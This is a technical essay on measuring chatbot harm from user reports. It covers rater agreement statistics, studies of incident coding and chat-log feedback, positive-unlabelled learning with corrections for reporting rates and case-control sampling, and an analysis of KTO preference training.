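The Dawid–Skene method estimates each rater's error rates from events that several people have labeled, and harm reports don't provide that overlap. One person files a report about one event, nobody else labels that event, and the person may never file another report. We therefore can't tell whether the person has a low threshold for calling something harmful or had a bad experience. A company can create some overlap by asking three trained raters to label each reported conversation, but those labels provide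 no information about the conversations that nobody reported.

The method also assumes that each event has one true label and that raters make their mistakes independently. If most raters overlook a wrong dose, it will label the answer harmless and rate the one person who noticed as less accurate. If disabled raters find an answer demeaning and the others don't, it will treat the smaller group as mistaken. Whether that is right depends on whose judgement the definition of harm gives priority to, which can't be determined from the labels.

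### Agreement among people who code incidents

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa or the similar Krippendorff's alpha. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of events and chance alone would produce agreement on a share $p_e$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It depends on how common harm is as well as on the raters. If two raters each flag 80% of harmful events and 1% of harmless ones, and make their errors independently, their kappa is 0.65 when half of the events are harmful. When 0.63% are harmful, their kappa is 0.27, even though they agree on 98% of events. Kappas from collections full of known incidents may therefore overstate how well raters would agree on ordinary conversations. In some of the checks by Rowe and colleagues, kappa was exactly zero because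 one annotator gave every item the same answer.

The largest study of incident coding here, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), concerns children. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents and measured agreement between two coders on a random 150, before the coders discussed their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system had failed. The conventional threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. When a news story left it unclear whether harm had fully occurred, the coders could mark a plausible worst case instead. Kappa for that mark was 0.58. Of the three measures, this one is closest to whether harm happened at all, which is the question a harm report raises.

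Some of the disagreement arises because coders have to choose one category. In one incident, a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues classified this as a loss of rights and freedoms rather than physical harm, because he had no bodily injury. Psychological harm might also have been a reasonable choice.

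Coders seem to agree more about technical facts than about harm. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures in services that run AI models by root cause, such as an infrastructure fault. When they checked 31 of the labels independently, kappa was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. Two researchers also reached 0.89 in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) when identifying the work tasks involved in each incident. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the people who designed the categories tried them on five security incidents and disagreed most about harm. Two of the three had less background in classifying harm, and five incidents are too few to establish much. The studies also used different categories and samples, so a gap between agreement on facts and agreement on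 harm is plausible but hasn't been measured.

Language models now do some of this coding, and researchers commonly test them by comparing their labels with people's. In *The Quiet Path*, a model's kappa against the researchers' agreed answers was 0.76. The researchers then refined its instructions and tested it again on the same 100 incidents, and its kappa rose to 0.97. Because they had used those incidents to refine the instructions, the second figure probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

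In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues tested a model that decides whether an incident matches a question such as "How many people did self-driving cars injure?" Three people judged a sample of incidents for that question, and four judged a sample for a question about chatbots. The table gives the average kappa for pairs of people and for the model paired with each person.

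| | Between people | Between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: the incident matches the question | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Self-driving cars: the harm in question occurred | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: the incident matches the question | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Chatbots: the harm in question occurred | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The model agreed with people on the overall decision about as well as they agreed with each other, but it did much worse on whether a self-driving car had caused the harm in question. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check and say it is too small to be a powered test of equivalence. They ran one model once, and one person's labels matched the model's so perfectly that they suspect the person may have seen them. Agreement with people would not establish that the model is accurate, since both could miss the same harms.

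### Disagreement about what is unsafe

Incident coders start with events that someone already considered harmful enough to report. Raters of ordinary model outputs don't have that earlier judgment to rely on. When the *DisaBench* annotators labelled models' responses as harmful or safe, kappa averaged only 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72 across pairs of annotators. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity (0.09) and erasure, the omission of disabled people (0.18). The near-perfect agreement on how to rank categories therefore did not carry over to single responses, which are what harm reports concern.

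*DisaBench* also gives each model's harm rate for the 382 responses on which both annotators agreed. Dropping the disputed responses makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also changes what the rate measures. If annotators disagree mostly about pity, the new rate will count few cases of it, and a model that is often condescending may look safer than it is.

Better instructions can reduce disagreement. In *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators judged how likely social media posts were to lead to harm offline. Agreement on about 500 items was 0.25. It rose to 0.53 after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added others and clarified the guidelines. They did not try to raise it further and published each annotator's labels separately, because they regarded the task as highly subjective. Separate labels let later users see whose judgement a harm rate reflects. Most of the incident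 studies instead settled disagreements by discussion and analysed the agreed labels, which hides how contested each case was.

In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) tried to measure individual users' thresholds from their ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. They scored each response for toxicity with an automatic classifier and averaged the scores for each user, giving more weight to responses the user disliked. The resulting profiles varied widely, but some of the variation may reflect which responses people saw rather than how sensitive they are. For example, a user who gives every response the same rating gets a profile equal to the average toxicity of the responses they saw. Diaconescu and colleagues call the profile a proxy for sensitivity, not a definitive account of what users find harmful.

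### Feedback in chat logs

Chatbot users often respond to a bad answer by typing "that's wrong" or rephrasing their question. These replies contain more information than a thumbs-down, so they can be used to test how consistent user feedback can be under fairly good conditions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, and WildChat comes from users who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs.

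Two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on what type it was. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to find feedback automatically, did much worse. On fully labelled conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback. A training set made this way would contain many errors even if every user had judged the answers perfectly.

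Users' praise was sometimes misleading too. The requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests, in some LMSYS cases to encourage it to go further. If a developer labels those answers good because of the praise, training will reward harmful answers. Refusals explained few of the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common whether users had praised the answer, complained or done neither.

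Liu and colleagues found that training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones can make it worse. They then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, once using the user's complaint and once from the original request alone. A reward model given only the original request scored the complaint-based rewrite higher in 19% of the LMSYS cases. When it was also given the complaint, the share rose to 48%. The ranking of the same two answers therefore depended on how much information the reward model had about what the user wanted. Training on the complaint-based rewrites helped on a set of short questions but not on a set of longer, more complex ones.

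In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful and that automatic judges fail to recognise the improvements. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, they asked a judge model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

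The argument relies on another model to decide whether each problem was fixed. In artificial tests, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert a known error into a good answer, those decisions agreed well with human ones (kappa 0.81). On real conversations, kappa was 0.24, based on 63 examples. The artificial tests are good evidence that a model can use accurate feedback and that a judge can miss the result. But the model that inserted the error also gave the feedback, so the feedback was far more reliable than an ordinary user's complaint. The evidence that real complaints are equally useful is much weaker.

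Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard much of the real feedback. A model judged that only 47.9% of it should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer who checked 165 of these verdicts agreed with 86.1% of them. In one example, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. The complaint was reasonable, but the recipe was not a bad answer to the original question. The researchers could recognise this because the user had explained the problem in words.

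## What can be inferred from cases nobody reported

An unreported conversation in a company's logs may or may not have done harm. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for training a classifier when some cases are known to be positive and the status of the rest is unknown.

The crudest approach is to treat every unreported case as harmless, much as Meta did with a reward model that treats missing feedback as a negative label. For some purposes this does no damage, even though some unreported cases may be harmful. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows what such a classifier predicts and when a simple correction can turn its output into a probability of harm.

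### From the chance of a report to the chance of harm

A company trains a classifier to tell reported conversations from unreported ones. Let $x$ be the classifier's input, such as the conversation's text and the user's country. If the scores are accurate, 2% of the conversations scored at 0.02 led to a report. The output is then $g(x) = P(R=1 \mid x)$, the chance of a report, but the company wants $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, the chance of harm.

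Elkan and Noto make two assumptions, which *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) sets out separately. There are no false reports, and people report every harmful case with the same probability $c$, whatever its features. This $c$ is the reporting rate, which earlier equations called $q$. A report then requires that the conversation did harm and that someone reported it, so

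$$g(x) = P(Y=1 \mid x) \cdot c, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{g(x)}{c}.$$

Suppose users report 2% of conversations of a certain kind, so $g(x) = 0.02$, and 5% of harmful conversations, so $c = 0.05$. The chance of harm is then $0.02/0.05 = 0.4$. Out of 10,000 such conversations, 4,000 did harm and users reported 200 of those. The other 3,800 are among the 9,800 unreported conversations, so an unreported conversation of this kind still has a 39% chance of having done harm. Elkan and Noto use this probability to train a better classifier. They enter each unreported case twice, in this example once as a positive with weight 0.39 and once as a negative with weight 0.61.

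They tested both methods on 2,453 protein records from a specialised database and 4,906 from a general one. An earlier manual search had found that 348 of the general records also belonged in the specialised database. A classifier trained with the weights, but without labels identifying those 348 records, was 95.7% accurate, compared with 96.0% for one trained on the full labels. This problem is much easier than the one harm reports pose, because almost nine in ten of the positive records were labelled.

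Unreported harm also distorts measurements of how good a classifier is. If a classifier picks out 1,000 conversations like those in the example, 400 of them did harm but only 20 have a report. Judged against the reports, only 2% of its choices appear correct, when the true figure is 40%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such measurements, including when some of the positive labels are wrong. The correction requires knowing what share of the unlabelled cases are positive, which for harm reports is usually what the company is trying to find out.

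### Estimating the reporting rate

Elkan and Noto prefer to estimate $c$ by averaging $g(x)$ over reported cases that the company held back from training. They reason that if a case was certain to be harmful given its features, then $P(Y=1 \mid x) = 1$ and $g(x)$ equals $c$. In the protein test, the estimates came within 0.15% of the true value of 0.876.

Even if every report is true, the estimate is therefore correct only if the features of reported cases make harm certain. In general, the average equals $c$ times the average chance of harm among reported cases, given their features. Suppose every reported conversation resembles those in the example, with $g(x) = 0.02$ and a 40% chance of harm. The company would then estimate a reporting rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%. Dividing $g(x)$ by that estimate gives 1, so the company would conclude that every such conversation does harm, and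 its estimate of the overall harm rate would be 2.5 times the true rate.

The protein records came close to meeting the condition, since a classifier could sort them with 96% accuracy. Whether harm reports meet it depends on the definition of harm. A transcript can show for certain that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about heart tablets, but not that the user followed it and fell ill. If a scheme requires actual harm, its estimate of $c$ will be too low. Elkan and Noto also consider estimating $c$ as the highest value of $g(x)$ in the data, which requires only that some cases be certain. But that estimate depends on a single score, which may be high by chance.

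False reports cause a different error. If one in 10,000 harmless conversations draws a complaint and the reporting rate is 5%, dividing the complaint rate by the reporting rate will make a kind of conversation that never does harm appear to do harm 0.2% of the time. This matters if real harm is about that rare.

### When some people report more than others

The weakest part of the method is its assumption that people are equally likely to report every harmful case. Suppose 1% of paying users' conversations are harmful and these users report 10% of them, while 5% of free users' conversations are harmful and those users report 2% of them. Both groups file one report per 1,000 conversations. If the company divides by a common reporting rate of 5%, it will estimate a harm rate of 2% for each group, which is double the true rate for paying users and less than half the true rate for free users.

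Unequal reporting can also make the classifier rank individual cases in the wrong order. A paying user's conversation with a 20% chance of harm has a 2% chance of being reported. A free user's conversation with a 60% chance of harm has only a 1.2% chance of being reported, so the classifier ranks it lower, although it is three times as likely to have done harm.

Most methods in the field assume that every positive case, here a harmful one, is equally likely to be reported, according to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018). The survey also describes a weaker assumption, that the more clearly positive a case is, the more likely it is to be labeled. Under that assumption, ranking cases by how likely they are to be reported would also rank them by how likely they are to be harmful. Some AI harms probably follow the opposite pattern. For example, a user whom a chatbot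 has persuaded of a delusion may be less likely to complain than one who got a wrong train time.

If the company knew the reporting rate for each kind of case, it could divide by that rate instead of a common $c$. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), Bekker and Davis assume that the labelling rate depends only on certain known attributes, and estimate that rate together with the classifier. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), Bekker, Robberechts and Davis argue that most positive-unlabelled data has some selection bias, for instance because people label the obvious cases. They found that allowing for this bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the labelling worked. A more recent paper, *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, argues that current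 methods either have to estimate a labelling rate for each case or make assumptions that are too restrictive.

### Comparing groups without knowing the harm rate

Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, estimate only how many times more common a condition is in one group than in another, not how common it is in either. They developed the method for intimate partner violence, which hospitals are thought to diagnose in only about a quarter of cases.

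The method allows each group its own reporting rate but requires three assumptions. There are no false reports. Within a group, people report every harmful case with equal probability. And cases with the same features are equally likely to be harmful in both groups. The chance of a report is then

$$P(R=1 \mid x, \text{group}) = P(Y=1 \mid x) \cdot c_{\text{group}}.$$

To see how this helps, suppose that only conversations about medicines do harm, and that free users have more of them:

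| | Paying users | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations about medicines | 10% | 50% |
| Harm rate in those conversations | 10% | 10% |
| Harm rate overall | 1% | 5% |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 2% |
| Reports per 1,000 conversations about medicines | 10 | 2 |
| Reports per 1,000 conversations overall | 1 | 1 |

The company sees only the first row and the last two rows. Paying users file five times as many reports per conversation about medicines. If those conversations are equally dangerous for both groups, paying users must be five times as likely to report harm. Since the two groups file the same number of reports overall, free users must suffer five times as much harm. The company can work out this ratio without knowing any of the harm or reporting rates. It still can't tell how much harm there is, because doubling every harm rate and halving both reporting rates would produce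 the same reports.

The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that conversations about medicines are equally dangerous for both groups. Suppose these conversations cause harm only 1% of the time for free users, who report 20% of those harms. The company would see the same numbers of reports, but free users would have half the harm rate of paying users, 0.5% against 1%. Using this method, the company would still conclude that free users have five times the harm rate of paying users.

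Shanmugam and colleagues offer some protection against this when the group with more harm overall also has more harm at every set of features, by a constant factor. They prove that their estimate is then a lower bound on the true ratio, and conclude that any group the method identifies as worse off really is worse off. But the example with 1% and 10% meets their condition, and the method picks the wrong group. In their proof, the estimate equals the true ratio divided by the constant factor. Paying users have twice the harm overall and ten times the harm per conversation about medicines, so the estimate is 0.2. This is below the true ratio of 2, as they proved, but anyone reading it would conclude that free users are worse off. The method identifies the right group only when the constant factor is smaller than the true ratio.

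They also provide two checks. One compares the method with a less restricted classifier, in which features can matter differently in each group. The other tests whether predicted report rates match actual ones within each group. Either check can reveal a wrong assumption, but neither can detect a constant factor, because the method includes it in the group's reporting rate and still predicts the reports perfectly.

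Shanmugam and colleagues tested their method on real hospital records, simulating which patients had a condition. Some earlier methods gave ratios more than four times too high, while theirs stayed close to the truth. The simulation followed the method's main assumption, that the same symptoms mean the same risk in both groups, so the results are good evidence that the method works when that assumption holds. In further simulations, its accuracy declined somewhat when up to 20% of the diagnoses were false.

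They then applied it to women's visits to American emergency departments, using diagnosis codes as features. In a national sample, they estimated that partner violence was 2.44 times as common among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, as among other patients. The estimate for a Boston hospital was 2.65, but the two figures are hard to compare directly because the Boston insurance data covered only patients on Medicaid and on Medicare, which mainly insures older people. Part of the difference between the Boston groups may therefore reflect age.

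The correction mattered most for income. Raw diagnosis rates showed no consistent trend with income, but the corrected estimates fell as income rose, from 1.16 times the rate among everyone else in the poorest quarter of postcodes to 0.87 times in the richest. Shanmugam and colleagues consider the corrected trend more plausible because earlier studies found the same one. Nobody knows the true rates among these patients, so agreement with earlier work is the best evidence available.

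An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), applied the method to data closer to AI outputs, about 448,000 comments on news sites. It counted a comment as toxic if most annotators said so. Among the comments without a toxic label, those the method scored highest had more annotators who considered them toxic. A company might look for unreported harmful answers in the same way. But annotators had read every comment, and the ones that missed the label were probably borderline, whereas even a very harmful conversation can go unreported.

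For a chatbot, the features would have to include whatever makes an answer more dangerous for one person than another. The same advice about heart tablets is riskier for a 75-year-old than for a healthy student asking out of curiosity, and the transcript may not show which of them asked. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* examines how much reporting rates would have to differ between groups to explain why one is overrepresented among the reports, without estimating the rates themselves.

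### Learning from repeated reports of one event

Another way to separate harm from willingness to report is to look at events that several people could report. Liu and colleagues did this with New York's street trees. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is down, and the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report.

Their model assumes that reports of an incident arrive independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$. They start the clock at the first report and stop it when an inspector or work crew deals with the tree, or after a fixed period. The estimate is

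$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\text{number of reports after the first}}{\text{total time watched}}.$$

If the city watches ten fallen trees for a combined 200 days after their first reports and receives 40 more reports, the reporting rate is 0.2 a day. The average wait between a tree falling and the first report is then $1/0.2$, or five days. Liu and colleagues leave the first report out of the count because every incident on record has one by definition. Including it would overstate the reporting rate in neighbourhoods where people rarely report.

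The city can also use the reporting rate $\lambda$ to estimate how many incidents it never hears about. An incident that lasts $T$ days goes unreported with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. At 0.2 reports a day, 14% of ten-day incidents would go unreported, and at half that rate 37% would. The estimate requires knowing how long incidents last, including unreported ones.

For a hazardous tree in poor condition, Liu and colleagues estimated an average delay of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to notice, the delays were 111 and 221 days. They checked the method against Tropical Storm Isaias in August 2020, for which they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. After they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For single incidents it was only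 0.20. The method is therefore useful for comparing kinds of incident but much less useful for predicting the delay for a particular tree. The fitted model also treats about two-thirds of incidents as able to draw only one report, so repeated reports can't reveal how quickly people reported them.

Liu and colleagues say that the method suits public incidents with independent witnesses and doesn't easily handle private ones such as food poisoning. Most chatbot conversations are private, so only the user can report a harm. The method might suit faults that many people encounter separately, such as a false statement about a public figure that an AI search tool shows to everyone who looks that person up. Staff would have to record each repeated report separately. The method would suit the GPT-4o update of April 2025 less well, because users saw each other's complaints online and their reports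 were not independent.

### Sampling unreported conversations as controls

A company that holds its own logs doesn't need to train a classifier on every unreported conversation. Suppose it has a million conversations and 1,000 reports. It can keep all the reported conversations and draw 9,000 of the other 999,000 at random as controls. Reported conversations then make up 10% of the training data instead of 0.1%, so the classifier's scores will be far too high if read as probabilities of being reported.

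Bayes' rule shows how to correct them. In log-odds,

$$\log \frac{P(R=1 \mid x)}{P(R=0 \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid R=1)}{P(x \mid R=0)} + \log \frac{P(R=1)}{P(R=0)}.$$

The first term on the right describes how reported and unreported conversations differ, and random sampling within each class doesn't change it. The last term depends only on how common reports are. It is $\log(1/999)$, or −6.91, in the full data and $\log(1/9)$, or −2.20, in the training data. Sampling has therefore raised every log-odds by 4.71, which the company has to subtract. In logistic regression, a standard type of classifier, it can subtract this from the constant term, or intercept.

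A raw score of 50% has log-odds of zero. After the correction it has log-odds of −4.71, which is a probability of about 0.9%. This is still the chance of a report. To get the chance of harm, the company then has to divide by the reporting rate, here 5%:

| Raw score | Chance of a report | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 80% | 3.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 7.5% | Impossible (150%) |

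Elkan and Noto point out that the chance of a report can't exceed the reporting rate, since even a case that is certain to be harmful is reported only 5% of the time. The 7.5% score in the last row is above that limit, which means that the classifier is inaccurate, some of the reports are false, or some users report more than 5% of harm.

The company can calculate the correction from its sampling plan alone. It kept every report and one in 111 of the other conversations, so the correction is $\log 111$, or about 4.71. An outside researcher usually can't do this because she doesn't know what fraction of all conversations her data represents. For example, she might compare complaints sent to a charity with conversations from a public collection such as WildChat, without knowing the fraction for either set. Elkan and Noto note that when researchers collect positive and unlabelled cases separately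 like this, they can't determine from the data how common positives are.

The controls also have to come from the same source as the reports. If the reports date from April and the controls from July, the classifier may learn to detect questions about tax returns, which are more common in April, rather than harm. The company should also remove anything the user wrote after the harmful answer. Otherwise the classifier can learn to detect the words "that's wrong", which wouldn't help it find users who were harmed but didn't complain.

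If a company's staff have time to read 500 conversations and want the ones most likely to have done harm, they can use the raw scores without these corrections, because subtracting 4.71 from every log-odds and dividing every probability by 0.05 leaves the order unchanged. The company needs both corrections if it wants to state a harm rate or alert staff whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10%. It also needs the sampling correction to compare scores from two classifiers trained with different proportions of controls.

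Neither correction fixes a ranking distorted by unequal reporting. If paying users report harm more readily, their conversations will be overrepresented at the top of the list. Staff who read those conversations will find real harm and may conclude that the classifier works well. They can find the harm it misses only by also reading some of the conversations it scored low.

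## Training a model against a reference point

A company with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or with staff who label conversations one at a time, can train its chatbot directly on those labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gambles. In that theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth, and each additional dollar matters less the further they are from that point. KTO calculates a reference point for a chatbot's outputs and trains the chatbot to produce outputs that count as gains relative to it.

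### One label, one update

KTO uses two copies of the chatbot. One is the reference model, which stays fixed, and the other changes during training. Each example consists of a prompt $x$, an output $y$ and a label, good or bad. KTO gives the output an implied reward,

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the output and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, its reward is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The two copies start out identical, so every reward starts at zero. Rewards can become large because changes add up over the words of an answer. If training makes each word of a 300-word answer 1% more likely, the answer's reward is about 3.

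The reference point, $z_0$, is in principle the average reward of the outputs that the model would now produce for the prompt. Generating those outputs would be slow, so KTO estimates $z_0$ from the examples it already has. It processes them in small batches and matches each prompt with an output that belongs to a different prompt. For instance, it might calculate the reward of some advice about heart tablets as a reply to a request for a pasta recipe. If the $m$ mismatched pairs in a batch have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the estimate is their average, or zero if the average is negative:

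$$z_0 \approx \max\left(0,\ \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{m}\right).$$

If a batch of four gives mismatched rewards of 3, −1, 5 and 1, then $z_0$ is 2 for every example in the batch. The documentation for Hugging Face's public implementation, *KTO Trainer*, recommends batches of at least four because smaller ones give poor estimates.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))] & \text{if the label is good,} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))] & \text{if the label is bad.} \end{cases}$$

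The weights $\lambda_D$ for desirable outputs and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable outputs are both 1 by default. The constant $\beta$, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the curve flattens as the reward moves away from $z_0$.

Suppose the woman with the heart condition clicks thumbs-down on the advice to stop her tablets. Training on other examples has raised that answer's reward to 7, and $z_0$ is 2. The loss is then $\sigma(0.1 \times 5)$, or 0.622. To reduce it, training lowers the log-probability of the answer with a strength of

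$$\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(0.5)\,[1 - \sigma(0.5)] = 0.1 \times 0.622 \times 0.378 = 0.0235.$$

If training could adjust the log-probability directly, a step size of 20 would lower it by 0.47. The answer would become 37% less likely, and the loss would fall to 0.611. If she had clicked thumbs-up instead, the same step size would have raised the log-probability by 0.47. In practice, training adjusts the model's weights, so it also changes the probability of similar answers.

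KTO treats $z_0$ as a fixed number during each update, although it depends on the model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that training therefore doesn't strictly minimise the stated loss, so in principle it could fail to settle on a solution.

### One baseline for every rater

$\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ has the same form as the threshold model, $\sigma(r - \tau)$, with $z_0$ in place of the rater's threshold. KTO therefore assumes that one number can replace the thresholds of all raters and prompts in a batch. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) instead trains on paired preferences. It raises the implied reward of the preferred output relative to that of the rejected one, so the rejected output serves as the baseline for that prompt.

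Since $z_0$ comes from the model's probabilities, it contains no information about how demanding a rater is. It also affects only the size of an update, because a good label always makes the output more likely and a bad label always makes it less likely. In the earlier example, the output of quality 2 gets 27% good labels because its raters are demanding, and the output of quality 1 gets 73% because its raters are lenient. With equal weights, KTO will on average make the first less likely and the second more likely, whatever $z_0$ is.

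Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the mismatched pairs bring $z_0$ closer to a human reference point, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged, but they offer no measurements of this. They also concede that a formula for gambles with money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ have more influence on which outputs KTO favours. Suppose raters give an output good labels a share $g$ of the time. The good labels push its probability up with a total weight of $g\lambda_D$, and the bad ones push it down with $(1-g)\lambda_U$. The output therefore becomes more likely if

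$$g > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}.$$

With equal weights, training makes an output more likely if more than half of its labels are good. When one label is much more common than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights until the total weight of the good labels is between 1 and 4/3 times that of the bad ones. With 1,000 good labels, 10,000 bad ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 13.33. (The paper misprints the upper limit as 10.33 but uses 13.33 in its experiment.) The share of good labels an output needs then falls from half to about 9% at the lower limit and 7% at the upper.

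About 9% of the labels in this example are good, so a weight of 10 amounts to comparing each output with the average. This makes sense if complaints outnumber praise only because annoyed users click more often. But if most answers really are harmful, the same weight will promote an answer that 90% of raters marked as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad labels more total weight than good ones when the aim is to prevent toxic outputs. They found their general rule by trial and error, and the best ratio differed between datasets.

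Harm reports contain only bad labels, so there are no good labels to weight. Hugging Face says some users have trained successfully on bad examples alone, and it recommends a conservative learning rate, which keeps each change to the model small. Such training makes the reported answers less likely, but the reports don't show which answers should replace them.

### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters and found that KTO did as well or better. In the most detailed comparison, they trained a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks.

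| | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a loss curve like DPO's | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO's advantage was not universal. On TydiQA, a test of answering questions in several languages, it scored 31.2 and DPO scored 36.5.

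Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, but KTO without it still beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one like DPO's, which doesn't flatten for the examples the model gets most wrong, lowered the scores much more, by 11.0 and 9.4 points.

The researchers also tested KTO with few good labels. They discarded up to 90% of the good examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones, and the KTO model still outperformed a DPO model trained on all the pairs. In another test, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the dataset's own. The KTO model won 65.2% of comparisons and the DPO model 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A KTO model trained on only one output per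 prompt, which reduced the training data by 72%, won 63.1%. Human judges also made 214 comparisons for each model. They preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

All of this training used datasets of paired preferences rather than harm reports. The researchers labelled each preferred output good and each rejected output bad, then treated them as separate examples. An output labelled good might therefore be the less harmful of two harmful answers. UltraFeedback's comparisons were also synthetic. GPT-4 judged most of the head-to-head evaluations of models, and it agreed with the human judges on only 66% to 69% of individual comparisons.

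Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on data with only one output kept per prompt, which they argue reproduces the conditions of naturally unpaired data. The experiment shows that KTO can learn without seeing both outputs, but it doesn't test whether KTO can cope with raters who have different thresholds for calling an output good or bad. Each label came from comparing two outputs for the same prompt before the researchers discarded one, so the rater's threshold didn't affect it. A thumbs-down on a deployed chatbot's output involves no such comparison and depends on the user's threshold.

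*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) used a similar shortcut to adapt KTO to image generators. It took pairs of images and labelled an image good if anyone had preferred it at least once, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. The KTO model beat a DPO model in a user study and on five automatic measures, but again the labels came from comparisons.

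KTO did less well in a later comparison of text models in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which tested ten training methods and a baseline on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to conversational questions, KTO came tenth of the eleven with an average of 8.78, while DPO tied for third with 9.05. Almost all the gap came from one model, Mistral, on which KTO scored 7.9 and DPO 8.9. On the other three, the two methods were within 0.1 of each other. KTO's large lead on mathematics in the original study is therefore poor evidence of a general advantage.

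### Labels that lose their effect

As a reward moves far from $z_0$ in either direction, the KTO curve flattens and the label has less effect on training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the effect shrinks as follows:

| Distance between reward and $z_0$ | Effect of the label, compared with the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 50 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.02% |

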